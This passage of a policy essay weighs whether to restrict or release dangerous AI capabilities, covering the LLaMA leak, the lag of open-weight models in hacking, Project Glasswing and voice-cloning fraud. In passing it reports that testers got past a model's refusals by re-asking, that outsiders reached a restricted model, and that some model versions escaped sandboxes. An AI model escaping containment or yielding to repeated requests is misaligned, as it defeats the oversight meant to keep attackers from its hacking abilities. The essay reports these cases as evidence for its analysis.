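Cocks's method stayed secret until other people reinvented it, but an AI model can be obtained by just copying a file. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Meta sent takedown requests, but too late to stop the models from spreading. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people quickly adapted them to ordinary equipment. One user ran the largest, with 65 billion parameters, on a single data-centre chip, and Simon Willison ran a smaller one on a MacBook. Another user connected a version to a chat service, where people got it to produce hate speech. That user said he had obtained his copy legitimately, so Meta's approval process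 might not have stopped him anyway.

Meta defended its approach to CyberScoop, saying it balanced "responsibility and openness". *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023) describes a June letter in which the two US senators wrote that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal. In July, Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak may have influenced that decision, but if Meta had already been planning it, the restriction would have lasted only about five months even without the leak.

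Meta's restriction was fragile because every approved researcher held a copy of the weights. If a developer keeps the weights to itself, its restriction is more likely to lose its value when another company publishes an equally good model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have tried to estimate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. They test the best open-weight model, find the most recent closed model it matches, and count the months between the two releases.

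Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This standard is generous to open models. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

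*How far behind are open models*, another 2026 analysis, uses 17 tests to measure how long open models take to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reached them in January 2025, 4.3 months later. Open models were recently four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions.

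Developers of open models may be training them, deliberately or not, to do well on the public questions. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, but it could be too high because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and those companies sometimes run the models badly.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attack it matched one released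 almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, and about as capable overall as one from December 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated, based on GLM-5.3, that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

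All these estimates measure how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, but a developer with a new model wants to know how long open models will take to match it. The two periods are similar only if progress is steady, and in 2026 it wasn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI warned that its own estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

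In July, Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models. It completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack, while they completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, the best models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 out of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

The estimates also leave out models that companies have not released. If the strongest closed model is one of them, open models are further behind than they appear.

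But an attacker may not need a model that matches the best one on average. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows only that the model could attack a small, poorly protected system that it had already entered. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long run of the simulation cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused to help, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

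### What a developer can plan for

The developer of a new AI capability can reasonably plan on about six months before a comparable model is free to download, but should be ready for that to happen in four. Eight to ten months is plausible for an ability that public tests measure poorly. The lead from a large jump in capability might last longer, but a developer would be unwise to count on that. These figures assume that nobody leaks or steals the model's weights, since a leak or theft could end the restriction in days.

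Restrictions delay the spread of a technology most reliably when it requires rare materials. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb after Fuchs supplied the design, and 80 years after Hiroshima only nine countries had nuclear weapons, although the basic physics had long been in textbooks. Governments can monitor uranium mines and enrichment plants more easily than they can monitor people copying files.

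The need for large amounts of computing power limits access for a shorter time. It stops amateurs more than wealthy companies or governments, and the cost of a given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. The largest open models are harder to run. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, is far too large for a laptop. But an attacker can rent machines that can run it, or pay a company that already does.

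A shortage of experts can also make a restriction last longer, though less dependably. Academics took about four years to rediscover Cocks's method, at a time when few people outside intelligence agencies worked on cryptography. But in early 1939, only two groups in the world were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and they got the answer within weeks of each other. A shortage of experts also protects secrets less well when AI can supply the expertise, as Mythos did when it found the flaw in HAWK.

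## Whether release helps defenders more than attackers

A developer that can restrict a technology for six months still has to judge whether doing so would make people safer. The delay is useful if attackers would gain more from a release than defenders, but it leaves defenders exposed for longer if they are the ones who would gain more. Shevlane and Dafoe list factors for judging which side would probably gain more.

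### What each side gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. If attackers are likely to make the discovery themselves or learn it from one another, publishing it adds little to the danger. They do not count the possibility that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher used that excuse, everything would be published. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

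To benefit from a publication, attackers must also notice it, understand it, and have whatever money, equipment or skills they need to use it. Someone with a ready-made program for breaking into a common type of server needs little else, but someone with a paper on enriching uranium still needs an enrichment plant.

Defenders gain most from a warning that tells them something they would not have discovered on their own. A large program may contain thousands of hidden flaws, so defenders benefit from learning which one attackers can use. A warning helps much less when a technology has a single, obvious misuse.

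Defenders also need a fix. Publication helps them more if it prompts many people to look for one, if a good one is possible, and if the fix can reach everyone cheaply. A website's owner can fix a weakness once for all visitors, but if the weakness is in a type of lock, the owner of every building that uses it has to buy new ones.

### Software flaws, viruses and faked voices

Most of these tests favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch, or correction, within weeks. It usually removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

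Computer security's custom of publishing flaws can do damage in fields where a software update can't fix them. Matt Blaze, the computer scientist who had found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, followed this custom in 2003 when he published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. Blaze wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy except to give up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

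Viruses can be even harder to defend against. Decades of work have not produced a vaccine for HIV, and a paper that helped someone make a virus that is as hard to vaccinate against would do little to help doctors stop it. If scientists could develop a treatment quickly, the case for publishing would be stronger. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because a blueprint for a machine that enriches uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

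Impersonation is hard to defend against because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Software could in principle detect a fake, but somebody would have to pay for it and let it listen to calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Forgers can also adapt, for example by discarding the fakes that a detector catches. When the researchers who built the text generator Grover used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many of them.

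In 2020, when most worries about AI misuse concerned fake text, voices and pictures, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. An AI model that finds software flaws belongs partly to each field. The flaws can be patched, which favours release, but the model can find thousands at once, and people have to write, test and install each patch. Whether release helps defenders then depends mostly on how fast they can do that work.

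### A worked example

The choice depends partly on how quickly defenders repair systems and how long the flaw stays secret. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 systems share a flaw. If the developer tells only vetted defenders, they fix 20% of the remaining systems each month. If it warns the public and publishes full details, defenders fix 40% each month, but attackers can exploit the flaw after one month.

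The alarm leaves 600 systems exposed when the attackers are ready. Secrecy leaves 1,000 × 0.8ᵀ exposed, where T is the number of months before attackers get the secret. That is 800 systems if secrecy lasts one month, 512 if it lasts three, and 262 if it lasts six. Secrecy therefore does better only if it lasts longer than about 2.3 months, when 0.8ᵀ falls to 0.6.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the vetted defenders can reach only half the systems, perhaps because the rest belong to small firms that were not invited, secrecy has to last more than seven months to do better than the alarm. If the developer instead warns everyone but withholds the method, and attackers need three months to work it out, only 216 systems are still exposed by then, fewer than after six months of secrecy. This kind of warning would be the best choice if defenders can fix the flaw without knowing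 the details.

The comparison also stops on the day the attackers are ready, although defenders keep working after that. If someone steals the secret unnoticed, the vetted defenders continue at their slower pace while the attackers are active. If we count the total time that systems are exposed to those attackers, secrecy has to last about six months to do as well as the alarm.

This simple model treats all systems as equally important, though a hospital's records matter more than a hobbyist's blog. It assumes that attackers know nothing at the start and that the developer can predict how long the secret will last. It also covers only one flaw. If a new tool finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the number of exposed systems could grow despite their efforts.

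### Does publishing a flaw speed up repairs?

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their colleagues tried to measure how much disclosing software flaws helps defenders and attackers, using data from the early years of the dispute over the practice. Their paper *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) combined records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public database, to compare how quickly companies released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure raised the chance of a patch being released at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers patched faster than makers of closed software.

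This finding supports Schneier's argument that publicity makes companies act. The effect is similar in size to the doubling in the worked example, but the researchers measured when companies released patches, not when users installed them.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks recorded by honeypots, which are decoy computers that let researchers watch attackers. On average, flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks than flaws that were either secret or public but unpatched. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a patch revealed a secret flaw, but a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

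A patch can therefore alert attackers to the flaw it fixes. It protects the people who install it but puts others at greater risk, at least for a while. These data are old and cover ordinary attacks, so they are weak evidence of how quickly attackers can respond with help from AI models. But they suggest that a developer should judge a disclosure by how many people will install the fix in the first days, as well as by whether a fix exists.

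Most researchers now set a deadline instead of choosing between secrecy and immediate publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker does so in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025, the team also began a trial under *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. This is a small-scale version of warning about a danger without revealing the method.

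### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 a coordinated disclosure went wrong for PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers who had examined PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws that let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

News of two critical flaws in PHP leaked a day before the planned announcement (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). PHP's developers released patches on 21 October, but some attackers had not needed the leak. Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the patches (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*), and several security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell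 Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). During those few days, some attackers knew about the flaws while secrecy kept website owners from learning of them.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell became widespread shortly after the patches came out. We would expect this from the honeypot study when a patch reveals a secret flaw. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ found that people spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had installed.

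The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, protected their sites by temporarily limiting access instead of waiting for a patch, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass break-ins, as SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

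The researchers had good reason not to publish everything at once, because nobody had a patch at that stage and full details would have let far more people attack. But an earlier warning without details might have helped once Amazon had seen an attempt. Website owners could have used those four days to find their copies of PHP and decide what to switch off.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

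Anthropic tried to give defenders a much longer head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was the 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, which automated testing tools had missed despite running the faulty line five million times.

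Anthropic decided not to offer this model to the public. Instead, in a large trial of differential access called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could use the model to check their own code and open-source projects.

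Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Partners would share lessons with one another where they could, and Anthropic committed to reporting publicly within 90 days.

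Anthropic also published hashes for many unpatched flaws that it could not yet describe. Each hash is a string of characters computed from the written details of a flaw. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. A match proves that the company had written the description by the date it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, which outsiders can check only when they see the details.

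The restriction on access to Mythos failed on the first day. A handful of people in a private Discord group reached the model on 7 April and were still using it two weeks later, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. They reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its systems, according to Tech Brew (2026). The group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

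David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He also thought that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily amateurs had got in. As far as anyone has reported, the group could use Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, an important option that Meta did not have after LLaMA's weights leaked.

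### What independent testers found

The UK's AISI tested Mythos soon after the announcement. In one set of exercises, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

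A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. As in Kimi K3's test, nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results provide little evidence about well-protected targets.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished between finding flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks, two skills that announcements tend to conflate. Mythos was clearly a large advance on tests that mostly measure turning known flaws into attacks, but its advantage at finding flaws was harder to establish.

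At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data that had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools. Curl's developers judged four of them to be false alarms and the fifth to be minor. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

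If Mythos improved most at carrying out attacks, and defenders could already find many flaws with public models, then withholding it hurt defenders less than readers might conclude from Anthropic's announcement. It still hurt them somewhat, because a model that can build a working attack can also confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves engineers from chasing false alarms.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

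By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws of all severities, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Anthropic did not report how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had patches.

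Anthropic has published better figures for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from its update and from a copy of its public dashboard that Openwall (2026) shared. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard in November. The figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
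| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The proportion of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month from a backlog that averaged roughly 3,000, or about 3% a month. The worked example assumed 20%. At 3%, six months of secrecy would leave more than 800 of the example's 1,000 hypothetical systems exposed. The true rate is probably somewhat higher because Anthropic does not hear about every patch. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

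Many of the flaws had not reached maintainers by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94% of them real, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic admits that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It had sent another 3,225 possible flaws directly to maintainers without an outside check. The November totals would have been higher if Anthropic had not stopped counting many reports that it found duplicated others (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

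VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. The same ledger had listed 202 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck also traced 442 flaws in public databases to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those recorded in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two.

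The count of fixed flaws is useful evidence that repairs are slow, though Anthropic's own total of 629 is a better estimate because the ledger withholds most details until a disclosure deadline passes. The finding of only two attacks is harder to interpret. It may mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck believes, or that defenders patched the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project. The count also covers only flaws credited to Anthropic, so it probably leaves out many that partners found in their own products.

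Maintainers' experiences differ widely. In May several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In October Anthropic opened a free, opt-in scanning service that sends open-source maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had published by early November and confirmed six as minor flaws, according to VulnCheck.

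The developer of radare2, a free tool for analysing programs, had a very different experience. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in one email at one in the morning. The reports were well written, and pancake found no false alarms among them. OpenAI's models had already checked the same code, and pancake had fixed everything they found. But radare2 has over a million lines of code, its only maintainer works on it as a hobby, and its published policy is to fix and disclose every known flaw within 24 hours.

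Mozilla, by contrast, had over 100 developers working for about two months on the project that produced its 271 fixes. Companies can also move quickly when they own the code. Anthropic says that customers of Claude Security, its scanning tool for businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after its release, using a weaker, publicly available model. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers were known to have patched by November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that defenders with staff and a moderately good model can patch more flaws than volunteers who receive reports from an excellent one.

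This also limits what developers can learn about tools like Mythos from the studies by Arora and Telang. Publicity speeds up repairs when a company has the staff to make them but would rather have those people work on something else. An unpaid maintainer with hundreds of reports is already short of time, so publishing the flaws would probably help attackers more than it would speed up the repairs.

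### How soon rivals caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). OpenAI had apparently caught up already. On 13 May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the simulated company attack in three of ten attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos that AISI tested.

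That comparison made the lead look shorter than it was. According to Epoch AI, some testers had used an early version of Mythos, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger version that succeeded six times out of ten. In June Epoch AI still considered Mythos much better than GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into attacks. But by 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore lasted at least two months and probably less than five.

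Attackers had to wait longer because OpenAI also restricted its models' strongest hacking abilities. In mid-October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, and Mythos had appeared roughly that long before. The open-weight model may still have been weaker than Mythos, which had been well ahead of the trend, but defenders could no longer safely assume that attackers had nothing comparable.

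### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic widened access in several steps. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people (Anthropic). The same month it released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, to vetted users.

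Anthropic then separated the public's access from the defenders'. Claude Fable 5 made the model broadly available with safeguards that blocked hacking work, including work that defenders might need. A government order suspended access to both models for a time. In August, businesses could begin using Mythos 5 through Claude Security to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches cannot ask the model for an attack, so the company can serve many more people without vetting each one as strictly.

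On 6 October Anthropic replaced its existing arrangements with three levels of vetted access and moved the Glasswing partners to one called Specialized Access. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. The public version limits what users can do in risky areas such as hacking and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for the fuller version. Mythos now starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set in April (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

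The public seems to lose little on ordinary work. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The arrangement depends on safeguards that, as late as June, Anthropic considered too weak for a public release. It also depends on the model staying within its limits, since vetting users would not prevent it from escaping a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape than earlier versions.

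### Was the head start used?

Large software companies made good use of it. They had the model, the right to change the code and enough engineers to do so. Firefox users, for example, received the repairs within weeks. Open-source maintainers used much less of it, and most of the flaws reported to them still had no known patch almost seven months after the announcement. It is unknown how many hospitals and small businesses had installed the available patches.

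Restricting Mythos in April was still probably the right decision. The model had improved most at turning flaws into working attacks, and a general release would have given attackers that ability when Anthropic had no adequate safeguards and defenders were already struggling with the flaws they knew about. The case for making so many defenders wait is weaker. Businesses could not scan their own code with a Mythos model through Claude Security until August, although they were the group that had shown it could patch quickly.

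Anthropic also put most of its money into the part of the work that was becoming easiest. In April it offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, this time partly for patching. Credits can pay for a model to suggest a patch, but a maintainer still has to find time to read, test and release it.

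## Whether an informed public can protect itself

Most people cannot patch software or alter the technology that threatens them. Telling them about a danger can protect them only by making them harder to fool, or by leading them to get banks, employers and governments to change the rules so that fooling someone does less damage. Voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's speech, is a good test of both. In 2024 OpenAI withheld its cloning tool, warned the public that such tools were coming, and recommended what to do about them.

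### Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said the company would preview the model but not release it widely. A small group of partners could use it if they got each speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. Doctors in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, with a sample from a video the patient had made for a school project.

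OpenAI asked banks to phase out voice authentication, in which a customer's voice works as a password. It also called for public education about deceptive AI content, policies to protect people's voices, and better ways to trace where a recording came from. It thought people needed to understand the technology "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". This was a very cautious form of iterative deployment, because the warning came well before the product.

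But other companies already sold similar tools. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his own Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. He had made the clone by uploading five minutes of speech to a free service from the start-up ElevenLabs. In 2025, Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical way to ensure the speaker had agreed.

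OpenAI has loosened its restriction slowly. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices in December 2025, but only for eligible customers. In September 2026, companies still had to apply through the sales team (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The speaker must record a set consent sentence, and OpenAI rejects a sample that does not match the voice in that recording. Any developer who pays for the service can create a voice from a written description, such as "a warm adult voice", but cannot name a person to imitate.

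The restriction has probably kept many fraudsters from using OpenAI's own model. It can't have done much to reduce voice cloning in general, so the public's safety depended mainly on the warning.

### Banks that still accept a voice

Two security specialists advised organisations to treat voice authentication as a dead technology a year before OpenAI told banks to give it up, and they doubted that software would be able to detect future fakes (IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023)). In November 2024 a BBC reporter, Shari Vahl, used a clone of her own voice to get past the checks of two major banks (NCFA's *Can Cloned Voices Crack Bank Security?* (2024)). In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint was "a crazy thing to still be doing" (Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025)).

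Several banks were still promoting voice identification in 2026. Lloyds Bank and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same group, both assured customers on their *Voice ID* pages that only they could reach their account information with their voice, three years after Cox had shown otherwise. The Irish bank AIB was still enrolling customers, according to its *What is Voice ID?* page. HSBC's *Voice ID* page still included the claim that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice", which is probably old text that nobody has corrected.

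These banks may be less exposed than their web pages suggest. Wells Fargo's *Voice Verification* combines the voiceprint with other identifying information, and banks can also check the caller's telephone number or delay an unusual payment. Journalists carried out the known break-ins on their own accounts, and banks have little reason to publicise any others. Replacing the system would cost money and annoy customers who like it. Still, the warning went to a few hundred well-staffed companies and had a clear remedy, yet some had not acted on it after more than two years.

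In April 2026 the Australian Taxation Office added a feature to its app that lets people check in under 30 seconds whether a caller really works there (Count's *New ATO Verify Call Feature Against Phone Scams* (2026)), so taxpayers no longer have to judge the voice themselves. But the office also lets taxpayers prove who they are by speaking, and Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* describes that system as an improvement in security.

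### What the fraud figures can show

In 2025 the FBI counted fraud involving AI separately for the first time. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints and losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. Most of the AI total, $632 million, came from investment fraud. Scams that clone a relative's voice to fake a distressed call for money accounted for just over $5 million, according to ScamWatchHQ.

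The true figures are certainly higher. The FBI counts a case only if the victim mentions AI (PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*), and a victim who never realised that the voice was fake won't mention it. The Consumer Federation of America put the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion (beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026)), about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have scaled everything up by the same factor, which adds no information specific to AI.

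One year of data can't show whether AI fraud is rising, but imposter scams as a whole clearly are. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to them in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency. Some of that growth came before good voice clones were widely available, and some may reflect better reporting. Losses might have been higher without the warnings, so the figures don't show that the warnings failed, but they also give no sign that the public has learned to protect itself.

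Wealthy and experienced people fall for scams too. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a fake WhatsApp message in the name of the head of its parent company, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller with the cloned voice of a partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini told the finance department to make the transfers, and the bank lost €95 million, of which about €36 million is still missing (Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026)).

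The fraud against Fideuram succeeded even though Italian executives had a warning a year earlier, when criminals cloned a government minister's voice and took nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti. The damage was limited because the bank's own monitoring quickly picked up irregularities in the transfers and authorities in three countries cooperated to recover more than half the money.

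### Teaching people to spot a trick

Measuring how much training or warnings help on average takes experiments rather than single cases. The best evidence about training comes from studies of phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. They randomly assigned staff to a control group or to one of several kinds of training, which appeared when someone clicked a bad link.

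On average, trained staff fell for the phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. If 150 people in an organisation of 1,000 would click on a convincing email, this kind of training would reduce that number to about 133, and an attacker may need only one. The employees' compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Part of the problem was that most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A better course might do more, but employers would have to get their staff to take it.

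Cloned voices are harder to judge than emails, which have an address to inspect. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and artificial speech, in English or Mandarin, to 529 people. The listeners caught the fakes 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

Newer artificial voices are more convincing. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers and found an overall accuracy of about 56% across sound, pictures, video and text. Training and other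 aids raised accuracy to around 65%.

Even the better of these scores would be little use on the telephone, because most calls are genuine. Suppose a listener receives 1,000 urgent calls from relatives, of which 10 are fake, and correctly judges 73% of each kind. The listener would catch about 7 of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 267 of the real callers. Roughly 97% of the listener's suspicions would be mistaken, and most people would soon stop acting on them. The laboratory listeners also knew that some of the voices were fake, and they had no reason to panic.

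### Warnings about a particular fake

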